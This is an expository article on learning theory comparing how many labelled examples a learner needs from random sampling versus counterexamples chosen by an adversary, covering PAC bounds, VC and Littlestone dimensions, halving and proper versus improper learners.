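# Learning from an adversary that chooses inputs: how many examples it saves

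## What is counted when a learner can call an adversary

In supervised machine learning, a program called the learner receives inputs with their correct outputs, such as medical scans marked normal or abnormal, and must find a rule that also gives correct outputs for new inputs. Learning theory studies how many of these labelled examples the learner needs. Its standard model assumes a fixed random sample, so the examples do not depend on the learner's current rule.

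Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studies learners that ask questions. In one kind of question, the learner submits a complete rule and receives either "yes" or an input on which the rule is wrong. Researchers call the party that answers a teacher, oracle, attacker or adversary, depending on how well-intentioned they assume it is. AI laboratories now use roughly this kind of procedure. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a language model reads. OpenAI used the attacker to train its model GPT‑5.6 to withstand them.

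An adversary that chooses inputs can replace hundreds of random examples with a handful of its own, or save none. The saving depends a good deal on what one counts and what the learner has to achieve.

### The two settings

In *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, Głuch and Urbanke compare the two arrangements by modeling each as an oracle, a procedure that the learner can call without seeing how it works. Both settings have a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them, and a target, which is the true rule. Both also have a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules the learner searches. The learner knows the hypothesis class but not the target or the distribution.

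The first oracle takes no input. Each call draws a random input from the distribution and returns it with its correct label. The second takes a hypothesis and returns either a counterexample (an input on which the hypothesis is wrong) or "yes" if there is none. Angluin named a call to the second oracle an equivalence query. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from these queries in rounds. In each round, the learner proposes a hypothesis, and the environment either accepts it or rejects it with a counterexample and its correct label. After a rejection, the learner proposes again. When there are only two possible labels, the correct label adds no information, because it must be the one the hypothesis did not give.

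A small class of rules on the points 1 to 1,023 illustrates the difference. The rule with threshold t labels every point from t upwards positive and every point below t negative. The threshold ranges from 1 (all points positive) to 1,024 (all negative), so the class contains 1,024 rules. The distribution is uniform, so each point has a probability of just under 0.1%. *Introduction to the PAC Model* (Wortman Vaughan, 2011) illustrates the same kind of rule with heights, where the target is the height at which people count as tall.

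### VC dimension, and whether the class contains the truth

The number of rules in a class is a crude guide to how hard the class is to learn. Learning theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have d = 1 because they can make any single point positive or negative, but no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative. d is still 1 with a million thresholds, or with the infinitely many thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which Zhang (2019), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Theory*, gives as an example of an infinite class that can be learned from a finite sample. Rules that split a plane with a straight line have d = 3.

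The threshold example is realizable, meaning that some rule in the class, here the target, makes no errors. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner aims for an error within ε of that of the best rule in the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the classical agnostic guarantee as order d/ε² examples, whereas the realizable bound has ε unsquared. The difference arises because one mistake is enough to discard a rule in the realizable setting, but when even the best rule can make mistakes, the learner has to estimate how often each rule errs. Estimating a frequency to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws. At ε = 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000, while 1/ε is 100.

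An adversary also helps less in the agnostic setting. A counterexample shows that a hypothesis errs but no longer rules it out, and if every rule in the class errs somewhere, the adversary can reject the learner's proposals forever.

### The PAC bound

The standard goal when learning from random examples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner must output a rule with error at most ε, where error is the probability that the rule mislabels a random input. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of labelled examples with which some algorithm meets this standard for every distribution and every target in the class. The lower bounds depend on the strong requirement that the algorithm succeed for every distribution.

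In the realizable setting the answer, up to a constant factor, is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

or d/ε for short when the confidence is fixed. Hanneke closed a gap that had stood for decades. The older upper bound, which holds for any learner that outputs some rule in the class consistent with the sample, has d·log(1/ε) where the formula above has d.

The factor 1/ε arises because a rule with error ε fails on a random input with probability ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε draws on average to see it fail once, a point Głuch and Urbanke also make. Most of the draws only confirm what the rule already gets right. If a rule has 1% error, the chance that 100 random examples all miss its mistakes is about 37%, and with 300 examples it is still about 5%.

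The factor d multiplies this wait when a class has many independent things to learn. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows this with d+1 points that the class can label in every possible way. One point has probability 1−4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. The labels of these rare points are unrelated, so the learner can only guess the label of one it hasn't seen, and it is wrong half the time. To bring its expected error down to ε, it must have seen about half of the rare points. A rare point turns up on average once in 1/(4ε) draws, so the learner needs at least about d/(8ε) draws.

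Now suppose an adversary answers the learner with counterexamples from the same d+1 points. Each counterexample is a point the learner had not yet corrected, so the learner is finished after at most d+1 of them, however small ε is. The number still depends on d, because the adversary can make the learner err on every one of those points.

### The threshold example, counted both ways

Suppose the learner should reach 1% error with 95% confidence on the 1,024 thresholds. It draws random examples and sets its threshold at the smallest point it has seen with a positive label (or at 1,024 if it has seen none). This learner errs on one side only: its threshold can be too high, never too low. Ten misplaced points amount to 0.98% error and eleven to 1.08%, so the learner fails only if no draw landed on the first eleven points from the true threshold upwards. A single draw misses them with probability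 below 0.99, and m draws all miss with probability below e^(−0.01m). Setting this to 5% gives

m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ) = 100 × ln 20 ≈ 300.

Other learners and proofs give different figures. Wortman Vaughan analyses a learner that puts its threshold midway between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. That learner can err in either direction, so the proof adds two chances of failure, and the bound becomes (1/ε) ln(2/δ), or 369 examples. The general bound for a finite class, as Zhang states it, is of order (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), where |H| is the number of rules. With the constant set to 1, it comes to 993, because it does not use the ordering of the rules. Hanneke cites a lower bound of ((1−ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), which is 297 at these settings. So 300 is about the fewest examples that can guarantee the result for every distribution, although slightly fewer suffice for the uniform distribution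 alone.

Finding the exact threshold by random sampling takes much longer. The learner can be certain only once it has seen the two points on either side of the threshold, the last negative and the first positive. Seeing one of them takes 1,023/2 draws on average, and seeing the other takes another 1,023, for a total of about 1,535. A 95% chance of seeing both requires about 3,760 draws.

A learner that receives counterexamples can keep a list of the thresholds that agree with everything so far, called its version space, and always submit the median one. Suppose it submits 512. If the adversary answers with point 700 and the label negative, the true threshold lies above 700, and the learner discards every candidate up to 700. If the answer is point 300 with the label positive, only thresholds 1 to 300 remain. The least helpful answer is a point right beside the submitted threshold, and even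 that removes half of the candidates. A list of 1,024 thresholds therefore shrinks to at most 512, then 256, and reaches a single threshold after at most 10 counterexamples.

The 10 counterexamples identify the target with certainty, while the 300 random examples allow 1% error. For 1% error, 6 counterexamples are enough, because they leave at most 16 candidates, and the median of 16 is at most 8 places off. If the tolerated error falls to 0.5%, the number of examples given by the random learner's formula rises from 300 to about 600, while the median learner needs one more counterexample.

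### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner submits and outputs only members of the hypothesis class. The learner in the example is proper because the median threshold is itself a threshold. An improper learner may use any rule, such as a majority vote among members of the class.

With random examples and two labels, whether a learner is proper makes little difference to the number of examples it needs. Hanneke's optimal learner, which is improper, trains many rules on overlapping parts of the sample and combines them by vote. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, report that for every VC dimension there are classes on which proper learners need an extra factor of log(1/ε), and that they never need more than that. For some important classes they avoid this factor. The support vector machine, a standard method for separating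 data with a flat boundary, is proper and reaches the optimal bound.

Learning from counterexamples can take many queries. Suppose each rule marks exactly one of 1,024 points as positive. A proper learner has to guess a point, and the adversary can answer each time with the guessed point, which eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need 1,023 queries. An improper learner needs only one, because it can submit "everything negative", and the only possible counterexample is the positive point.

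Braverman and colleagues give reasons to hesitate before making learners improper. Suppose the class consists of all rankings of some items and the learner submits, for each pair, the order found in most surviving rankings. The result can put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. They also point out that updating a model within a fixed architecture is proper learning by construction, and that votes over many models take a lot of computation to run.

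### Examples, calls and computation

Sample complexity counts labelled examples. Oracle complexity counts calls to the adversary or another helper. The two counts are nearly equal in the threshold loop, with 10 counterexamples and perhaps an eleventh call that returns "yes", but in general they differ. The oracle in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) can return several counterexamples to one hypothesis, and the learner of Głuch and Urbanke requests a whole batch with each call. Calls can also outnumber examples. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro start from a random sample and repeatedly call an attacker on inputs derived from it. They give one learner that makes few calls and another that can need fewer random examples for some classes but has a far larger bound on its calls.

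A call also takes much more work to answer than a request for a random example, because someone has to find a counterexample. Angluin shows that the learner can do without the adversary by replacing each equivalence query with a test of its hypothesis on random examples. If the hypothesis gets one wrong, that example is the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner stops and outputs the hypothesis. For the i-th query, (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) draws are enough to keep the total risk of stopping too early below δ. At 1% error and 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), this means up to about 370 draws for the first query and about 1,000 for the tenth. Running the median learner this way would waste data, since it could reach the same error and confidence directly from 300 random examples. Its ten counterexamples save work only if an adversary is already available and can find failures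 faster than random testing.

Computation is counted separately, for both the learner and the adversary. A learner can keep track of the thresholds still consistent with the data by storing two numbers, but most classes have no such shortcut. A majority vote would need only log₂ N queries for N rules, but it requires an explicit list of all surviving hypotheses, which Angluin calls infeasible for most domains. A learner that cannot inspect its class and can only call a procedure that fits a rule to data may make more mistakes. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online* (2025) proves that for some classes such a learner makes on the order of 2^L mistakes, where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best unrestricted learner. As for the adversary, Montasser and colleagues remark that a perfect attack is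 generally intractable even when the allowed changes to an input are simple to describe, and a small bound on the number of calls is of little use if the adversary cannot compute the answers.

### Average error, exact identification and robust error

PAC learning requires low average error, while the loop in its original form requires exact identification, meaning a rule that agrees with the target on every input. When comparing random examples with counterexamples, we can't treat one goal as just a stricter version of the other. For the class in which each rule labels exactly one of the 2^n strings of n binary digits positive, Angluin proves that exact identification by proper equivalence queries takes 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case, whereas the number of random examples that suffices for PAC learning grows only linearly with n. The PAC learner can manage with so few because it may output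 a rule with the wrong positive point, provided the error this causes is rare.

How much a rare error matters depends on who supplies the inputs later. A threshold rule that is ten places off has an error just below 1% on random inputs, but someone who can choose any input can submit one of the ten misclassified points every time. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the concern that safety arguments based on an AI system's average behaviour do not give high assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare, unsafe states.

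When an attacker can change inputs only in limited ways, a learner can aim for low robust error. The attacker starts from a random input and may replace it with any member of that input's perturbation set, the set of allowed altered versions. A rule's robust error is the probability that, for a random input, the rule gives at least one member of this set a label different from the original input's label.

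In the threshold example, that last detail means that a learner can identify the target exactly and still have robust error. Suppose the attacker can move a point by up to 20 places and the true threshold lies somewhere in the middle of the row. The attacker can then push any of the 20 points just below the threshold across it, and any of the 20 points from the threshold upwards. The target therefore has an average error of zero but fails on 40 of the 1,023 points, a robust error of 3.9%. No threshold rule does better here. Zero robust error would be possible only if the data left a gap around the threshold too wide for the attacker to move a point across.

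### Forms of access

Angluin assumes a worst-case adversary, which may return any counterexample, so a method succeeds only if it works for every possible choice. A milder adversary draws the counterexample at random from the hypothesis's errors, and for proper learners the difference can be large. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) shows that an expected log₂ n random counterexamples are enough for any finite class of n rules, while worst-case counterexamples can require a number of queries proportional to n.

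The learner can also make a membership query, in which it picks an input and learns its label. Learning a threshold this way is ordinary binary search.

Montasser and colleagues define a more restricted helper, the perfect attack oracle. Given a hypothesis and one labelled example, it either returns an allowed perturbation of the example that the hypothesis mislabels or certifies that none exists. Attack programs used in practice sometimes miss a perturbation that would have worked, so a failed attack doesn't certify that none exists.

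| Form of access | What the learner supplies | What comes back | With the 1,024 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case counterexample | A hypothesis | Any input it gets wrong, possibly the least helpful one | At most 10 identify the target |
| Random counterexample | A hypothesis | A random input among those it gets wrong | At most 10, fewer on average |
| Learner-chosen input | An input | Its label | 10 labels identify the target |
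| Perturbation of a training input | A hypothesis and a labelled example | An allowed change that the hypothesis gets wrong, or proof that there is none | Finds failures only within the allowed shift of the example |
| Imperfect attacker | A hypothesis and a labelled example | Perhaps a change that the hypothesis gets wrong | May find nothing although a failure lies within reach |

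## Counterexamples chosen by a worst-case adversary

The 1,024 thresholds are easy to learn even from an adversary, since its least helpful counterexample still removes half of the candidates. In other classes, an adversary can answer truthfully many times and reveal almost nothing. In Angluin's model, a bound on the number of queries has to hold even against an adversary that knows the learner's method and tries to make the process last as long as possible. This adversary doesn't have to choose a target at the start, as long as some rule in the class agrees with every answer it has given so far.

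A counterexample helps the learner much more than the verdict that its hypothesis is wrong. For example, the target may be a rule that requires some of n yes/no features to be present and others to be absent, such as "fever and no rash". The learner starts with a hypothesis that requires every feature to be both present and absent, which makes 2n conditions that no input can satisfy together. Each counterexample is an input that the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects, so the learner deletes the conditions that the input violates. Angluin's bound for this method is 2n + 1 queries, or 41 for 20 features. If the adversary only answers "yes" or "no", then even a learner that can also ask for the labels of inputs it picks itself may need 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 features.

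### Queries and online mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that asks no questions. An adversary chooses the inputs and their order. The learner predicts the label of each input and finds out whether it was right before seeing the next one. The measure of performance is the largest number of mistakes the learner can make, however long the sequence runs.

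Online learning from inputs chosen by an adversary is almost the same problem as learning from equivalence queries. A deterministic online learner would predict some label for every possible input, so at each point its predictions define a complete rule. A query learner can submit this rule, feed the counterexample to the online learner as its next input, and submit the updated rule. Each counterexample is an input the online learner gets wrong, so if the online learner makes at most M mistakes, the query learner needs at most M + 1 queries, counting the final one that gets the answer "yes". Conversely, an online learner can predict with a query learner's latest hypothesis until it makes a mistake, then give the query learner that input as a counterexample.

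Online learning and learning with equivalence queries differ in how long the learner waits for a mistake to be exposed. An online adversary can repeat a familiar input a million times before it shows the first hard one, so a mistake bound does not limit how long the learner takes to finish. With equivalence queries, every answer other than "yes" exposes a mistake, because the adversary finds an input that the learner's hypothesis gets wrong.

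### Halving

The median strategy for thresholds is a case of the more general halving algorithm, which submits the majority vote of the version space. The submitted rule gives each input the label that most of the surviving rules give it. For a class of N rules, the learner needs at most log₂ N counterexamples. The majority vote mislabels each counterexample, so at least half of the surviving rules mislabel it too, and the learner discards them. After t counterexamples, at most N/2^t rules remain. The target is always among them, so N/2^t is at least 1, and t is at most log₂ N.

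This number grows slowly with the number of rules. A million rules take at most 19 counterexamples and a billion take at most 29. If b bits are enough to write down any rule in the class, there are at most 2^b rules, so the learner needs at most b counterexamples.

Computing the majority vote is usually the obstacle, but for some classes it is easy. In the example with the 2n conditions, the learner's hypothesis requires every condition not yet deleted, and this is the same as the majority vote. An input that meets all the remaining conditions satisfies every surviving rule. If an input violates even one, at least half of the surviving rules reject it, because for each surviving rule without that condition, the same rule with the condition added also survives.

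In other problems, a learner can accept more mistakes in return for less computation. Suppose an alarm should sound whenever at least one of three sensors is on, and the three are hidden among 1,000. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three sensors, so halving makes at most 27 mistakes, but it must evaluate up to 166 million rules for each prediction. A learner that starts with all 1,000 sensors and strikes out those that were on during a false alarm needs little computation, but an adversary can make it strike them out one by one, causing 997 mistakes. Littlestone's algorithm Winnow falls in between. It keeps one weight per sensor, initially 1, and predicts an alarm when the weights of the active sensors add up to more than 500. After a false alarm, it sets the weights of the active sensors to zero, since none of those sensors can be relevant. After a missed alarm, it doubles the weights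 of the active sensors. With k relevant sensors among n, Littlestone proves a bound of 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, or at most 61 here.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The upper bound of log₂ N mistakes can be far too high. If each rule marks exactly one of n points as positive, halving makes at most one mistake, however large n is. Littlestone wrote the adversary's strategy as a tree and used it to find the exact number of mistakes the adversary can force.

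Each branching point of a mistake tree has an input, and its two branches stand for the two possible labels of that input. A tree of depth k is complete if each of its 2^k paths from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. For example, the eight thresholds on the points 1 to 7 have a complete tree of depth 3, with point 4 at the top, points 2 and 6 below it, and points 1, 3, 5 and 7 below those. Each of its eight paths agrees with exactly one threshold. The Littlestone dimension L of a class is the depth of its deepest complete tree.

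An adversary with a complete tree of depth L can force any deterministic learner to make L mistakes, whatever rules the learner may submit. The adversary presents the input at the top of the tree, declares the learner's label wrong, moves down the branch with the other label, and repeats. When it reaches the bottom, some rule in the class still agrees with every label it has given.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes. For an input x, it divides the surviving rules into those that label x positive and those that label it negative, then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension L, because placing x above their two trees would then give a complete tree of depth L + 1. So if the prediction is wrong, the surviving group has dimension at most L − 1. After L mistakes the dimension is zero and only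 one rule is left, since any two different rules disagree on some input, and that input alone makes a tree of depth 1.

The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal, so an improper learner, which can submit any rule the algorithm produces, needs exactly L + 1 queries in the worst case, including the final one, which the adversary accepts. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) states this for infinite classes as well.

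Halving sometimes misses this optimum because it counts rules and ignores how hard they are to tell apart. Littlestone gives an example with nine rules on eight points. Five of the rules each mark a different one of points 1 to 5 as positive and everything else as negative. The other four all mark point 6 as positive, and each gives points 7 and 8 a different combination of labels. When point 6 comes up, halving predicts "negative" because five of the nine rules do. If that is wrong, it can make two more mistakes on the four remaining rules, for a total of three. The optimal algorithm predicts "positive", because the group of four has dimension 2 and the group of five only dimension 1, and it never makes more than two mistakes.

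The VC dimension d is at most L. If a class can label d points in every possible way, the adversary can build a complete tree of depth d by using the first point at the top, the second everywhere on the next level, and so on.

### Thresholds on a line

L can exceed d by any amount. Littlestone's example is a class of 2^n thresholds, for which d is 1 and L is n. If the threshold may be any real number between 0 and 1, L is infinite. Whatever rule the learner submits, the adversary can declare its label for the point 0.5 wrong, which leaves either the thresholds below 0.5 or those above it. The adversary then does the same at the midpoint of the remaining interval. The interval never shrinks to a single threshold, so the learner never identifies the threshold exactly. This strategy also works against an improper learner, because the adversary only needs to know the submitted rule's label for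 one point.

From random examples this class is as easy as before: 300 still give 1% error with 95% confidence, since the argument for that figure did not depend on how many thresholds there were. The later counterexamples concern errors that random inputs would almost never hit. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the learner always submits the midpoint of the remaining interval. After 20 counterexamples its error is below one in a million, and the adversary can still carry on. (A learner that does not know the distribution cannot read its error off the width of the interval in this way, because the inputs may be concentrated inside it.)

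For L to be infinite here, the thresholds must also have unlimited precision. A computer that stores thresholds as 64-bit numbers can represent at most 2^64 of them, so 64 counterexamples would identify the right one.

### What properness costs

For the rules that mark exactly one of n points as positive, L is 1, but a proper learner may need n − 1 failed queries because the adversary can keep returning the point the learner has just guessed. Each of these counterexamples tells the learner only that its guess was wrong. Allowing the learner to ask for the labels of chosen points as well does not help, because the adversary can answer "negative" each time, which also rules out only one point.

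An improper learner avoids this by submitting the all-negative rule. The adversary's choice of counterexample matters just as much. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) proves that if the adversary had to draw counterexamples at random, a proper learner would need at most 2L queries on average for any finite class.

The all-negative rule is useful because it agrees with some rule in the class on any n − 1 of the n points, so one has to look at all n points to see that it does not belong to the class. Chase and Freitag use this idea to bound the number of queries a proper learner needs. The consistency dimension, written c, is the smallest number such that the learner is allowed to submit any rule that, on every set of c inputs, agrees with some member of the class. For a proper learner, c is n when the class is the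 n single-point rules but only 2 when it is the thresholds. Any labelling of the row that is not a threshold rule has a positive point to the left of a negative one, and no threshold agrees with it on those two points.

Chase and Freitag prove that the number of queries, including the accepted one, is at least L + 1, at least c, and, when c is greater than 1, at most c^L. Equivalence queries can identify the target within some fixed number of queries exactly when both L and c are finite.

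To see where c^L comes from, suppose the learner works out the rule that the Standard Optimal Algorithm would submit. If the learner is allowed to submit this rule, any counterexample lowers the Littlestone dimension by at least one. If not, there are c inputs such that every member of the class, including the target, differs from the rule on at least one of them. Wherever the target differs, the remaining candidates have a lower dimension. The learner does not know which input that is, so it tries the c possibilities in turn. Each can split into c more at the next level, and there are L levels.

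For the single-point rules, both bounds equal n, so no other strategy would let the adversary force more queries. For thresholds, c^L is far too high. Chase and Freitag show separately that when c is 2, a proper learner needs exactly L + 1 queries, so requiring the threshold learner to guess only rules in the class adds no queries.

Their example shows that, in general, the exponential bound cannot improve by much. The target is a three-digit code. The inputs are all the possible beginnings of codes, such as "4", "47" and "472", and the rule for a code labels its own beginnings positive and everything else negative. If a proper learner submits the rule for 472, the adversary can reply that "472" is negative. This rules out only one of the 1,000 codes and doesn't reveal whether "4" or "47" was right, so the learner may need 1,000 queries. An improper learner can start with the all-negative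 rule and receive a correct beginning, say "4". It then submits the rule that labels only "4" positive, and the next counterexample must be a longer correct beginning, so three counterexamples are always enough.

| Class | d | L | c for a proper learner | Queries, improper | Queries, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 thresholds | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,024 single-point rules | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 |
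| 1,000 three-digit codes | 1 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 1,000 |

The query counts are for the worst case and include the final, accepted query. All three classes have VC dimension 1, so the general PAC bound for random examples is the same for each, but the number of queries ranges from 2 to 1,024.

In the code example c is only 11, far below the 1,000 queries needed. Chase and Freitag get a sharper measure, the strong consistency dimension, by applying the same test to rules that leave some inputs unlabelled. It equals 1,000 here. In general, the number of queries is at least the strong consistency dimension and, for a finite class of N rules, at most about ln N times that dimension.

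A learner can also be allowed to submit some rules outside the class, but not all. Chase and Freitag consider a learner that may submit any rule that, on each set of L + 1 inputs, agrees with some member of the class. They prove that this enlarged collection has the same Littlestone dimension as the original class and reduces c to at most L + 1. For the single-point rules, the enlargement adds only the all-negative rule.

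### Finite automata

Angluin (1990) showed in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the weakness seen with the single-point rules also occurs with finite automata, a standard class. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Angluin proved that no algorithm can identify every automaton with a number of equivalence queries that grows polynomially with the automaton's size, if each hypothesis must itself be an automaton of polynomial size. The proof requires no unproven assumption about computational complexity.

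The construction uses strings made of n blocks, each with two halves of n bits. For each block, the target specifies one position where the two halves must have the same bit. There are n^n ways to choose these positions, and for each choice, an automaton with 3n² + 2 states can check whether a string meets the requirement. A majority vote would find the target after at most n log₂ n counterexamples. However, an automaton that computed this vote would need more than polynomially many states, so the learner cannot submit it.

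The adversary exploits the limited memory of any automaton the learner submits. If the two halves of every block are identical, the string meets the requirement for any choice of positions. To accept all such strings and nothing very different, an automaton would have to store the whole first half of a block while it reads the second, which takes exponentially many states. In a smaller automaton, at least one pair of first halves that differ in more than a quarter of their bits must lead to the same state. The automaton therefore either rejects a string with identical halves or accepts one whose halves differ in more than a quarter of their positions in every block. In the first case, the adversary returns the string, which rules out no candidate targets because they all accept it. In the second, the adversary returns the string as one that the target rejects, which rules out only the targets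 that would have accepted it, at most a fraction (3/4)^n of the total. Each answer removes so few candidates that the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial.

Angluin proves similar results for context-free grammars and for logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "and" clauses). These results all depend on the form in which the learner must write its hypotheses, and none rules out efficient PAC learning. For finite automata, the learner can avoid the difficulty if it can also ask for the labels of strings it chooses, as Angluin had shown in 1987.

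### Random examples in place of the adversary

When a small error is acceptable, random labelled examples can do the adversary's job. Angluin's conversion replaces the i-th equivalence query by a test on

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random examples, rounded up, and the learner outputs the first hypothesis that passes.

The conversion fails only if a hypothesis with error above ε passes its test. Each example misses such a hypothesis's errors with probability below 1 − ε, so all q_i examples miss them with probability below

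(1 − ε)^(q_i) ≤ e^(−ε·q_i) ≤ δ/2^i.

Over all the tests, these risks sum to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The tests get longer because each one is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass, and the learner may not know in advance how many tests there will be.

A fixed dataset is enough, but each test needs examples that the learner has not used yet, because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis was chosen before the examples were drawn. A hypothesis built from certain examples will tend to fit them even if it is inaccurate on others. For the 1,024 thresholds at 1% error and 95% confidence, ten tests take up to about 6,800 examples in total, compared with 300 for the simple random learner.

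Because each test is longer than the last, long runs need many examples. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, allow the i-th test a risk of δ/(i(i+1)) instead of Angluin's δ/2^i. These risks also add up to δ, but they shrink more slowly, so the length of a test grows with the logarithm of i. For 100 queries at the same error and confidence, the total falls from about 380,000 examples to about 103,000. They also tried both schedules on 80 randomly generated data tables, where the task was to learn which attributes imply which others by asking whether particular implications hold. The average number of questions fell from about 91,000 to 44,000.

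Gavaldà (2008), in *More Efficient Conversion of Equivalence-Query Algorithms to PAC Algorithms*, had already remarked that on the order of (Q/ε) ln(Q/δ) examples are enough for Q queries, and then gave a different procedure that needs fewer. This procedure keeps testing old hypotheses on each new example while the learner moves on to new ones, and outputs the first hypothesis to pass its test. The expected number of examples is Q/ε plus terms that grow more slowly with Q. Each answer from the adversary therefore replaces roughly 1/ε random examples, which is the average wait for an error of probability ε to show up. The slower-growing terms still matter at moderate Q. At Q = 100, with ε and δ as before, Gavaldà's stated bound is about 224,000 examples, of which Q/ε accounts for only 10,000.

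The bounds from all these conversions depend on Q, the number of queries the original learner makes, which can be a poor estimate of how many random examples a class needs. For thresholds on the real line, no finite Q exists, so the conversions give no bound, although 300 examples are enough.

Efficient PAC learning does not imply efficient exact identification, as Angluin's single-point rules show. A PAC learner for these rules draws enough examples that it very probably sees every point with probability above ε/2. If none of the examples is positive, it guesses any point it has not seen. That point and the true one each have probability at most ε/2, so a wrong guess has error at most ε.

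## Counterexamples chosen at random or by a fixed rule

With 1,024 single-point rules, a proper learner may need 1,023 counterexamples, because the adversary can keep returning the point the learner has just guessed. A wrong guess and the target disagree on exactly two points, the guessed one and the true one, and returning the true one would reveal the target. If the adversary instead picks between them with equal probability, each wrong guess has a one-half chance of revealing the target, so the learner needs at most two counterexamples on average, plus a final query that the adversary accepts. The chance of needing more than ten counterexamples is below one in a thousand. The learner is still proper and still identifies the target exactly.

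### Random counterexamples

Angluin and Dohrn assume the inputs have a fixed probability distribution, which the learner knows. The adversary draws each counterexample from this distribution, restricted to the inputs on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

To see why an expected log₂ n counterexamples are enough for n rules, take two surviving rules A and B and an input on which they disagree. With two labels, every surviving rule agrees with either A or B on that input. If the learner submits A and the target is B, the counterexample removes the rules that agree with A, and if A and B are swapped, it removes the rules that agree with B. The fractions of surviving rules removed in the two cases add up to 1, so for any pair of rules, at least one of the cases removes half or more of the surviving rules on average.

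The learner has to choose a hypothesis to submit without knowing the target. Angluin and Dohrn prove that when counterexamples are random, at least one of the remaining hypotheses will eliminate half or more of them on average, whatever the target. They do this by showing that there can't be a cycle in which hypothesis A eliminates less than half on average when B is the target, B does when C is the target, and C does when A is the target. Their Max-Min algorithm calculates the average fraction each remaining hypothesis would eliminate if the target were the least favourable one, and submits the hypothesis with the highest result.

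Chase and colleagues measure progress by the drop in the Littlestone dimension L instead of the number of rules removed. They show that the learner can always guess a surviving rule whose counterexample lowers L by at least 1/2 on average, whatever the target, so it needs at most 2L counterexamples on average. For the 1,000 three-digit codes, where L is 3, that is at most 6, compared with the 999 that a worst-case adversary can force. Angluin and Dohrn had already shown that no such bound is possible in terms of the VC dimension alone.

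Random counterexamples also help with finite automata, where worst-case counterexamples can force a superpolynomial number of queries. Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021), in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, put the expected number of queries with random counterexamples at order s log s for automata with s states over a two-symbol alphabet. This figure does not include computation. A learner that runs Max-Min must still examine every automaton not yet ruled out, and the number of these grows at least exponentially with s.

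Max-Min takes a lot of computation even for small classes because it compares every surviving rule with every other on every input. For 1,024 rules on 1,023 points, that is about a billion steps per round. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2021) gives a method that needs about a million. The learner computes the majority vote, as in halving, and then submits the surviving rule that agrees with the vote most often. This rule agrees with the vote at least as often as the target does, so the target has the minority label on at least half of the inputs where the two rules differ. A counterexample at any of those minority-label inputs removes at least half of the surviving rules.

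Each counterexample removes at least a quarter of the candidates on average, so the bound is log₄⸝₃ n, or about 24 counterexamples for 1,024 rules, compared with 10 for Max-Min. The bound may be higher because the proof is loose, not because the method is worse. In Bhatia's simulations on randomly generated classes of up to 400,000 rules, the learner needed about a third as many counterexamples as the bound, and on classes of up to 2,000 rules it did as well as Max-Min.

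A learner that submits an arbitrary rule consistent with the data may gain little from random counterexamples. Bhatia's bound for such a learner is of order (1/ε) log(n/δ), the same as for ordinary random examples. Suppose 100 of the 1,024 points share 99% of the probability equally, the others share the remaining 1%, and the target is one of the rare points. A learner that guesses the common points first nearly always receives its own guess as the counterexample, and it has about a 90% chance of going through all 100 without finding the target. If it always guesses the rarest remaining point, it needs at most two counterexamples on average, because the target is at least as likely to come up as the guessed point.

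### Symmetric adversaries

The argument about A and B depends on one property of random counterexamples: their distribution stays the same if the hypothesis and the target swap places. Braverman and colleagues call any adversary with this property symmetric. If CE(h, c) is the distribution from which the adversary draws its counterexample when the learner submits h and the target is c, then the adversary is symmetric if

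CE(h, c) = CE(c, h)

for every two different rules h and c. The distribution may also depend on the hypotheses the learner submitted earlier.

An adversary can go through the inputs in a fixed order, such as from shortest to longest, and return the first one on which h and c disagree. Random counterexamples work the same way, except that the adversary draws the inputs at random. Researchers who study automata often assume a fixed order. In *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025), the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, although the learner may also ask for the labels of strings it chooses.

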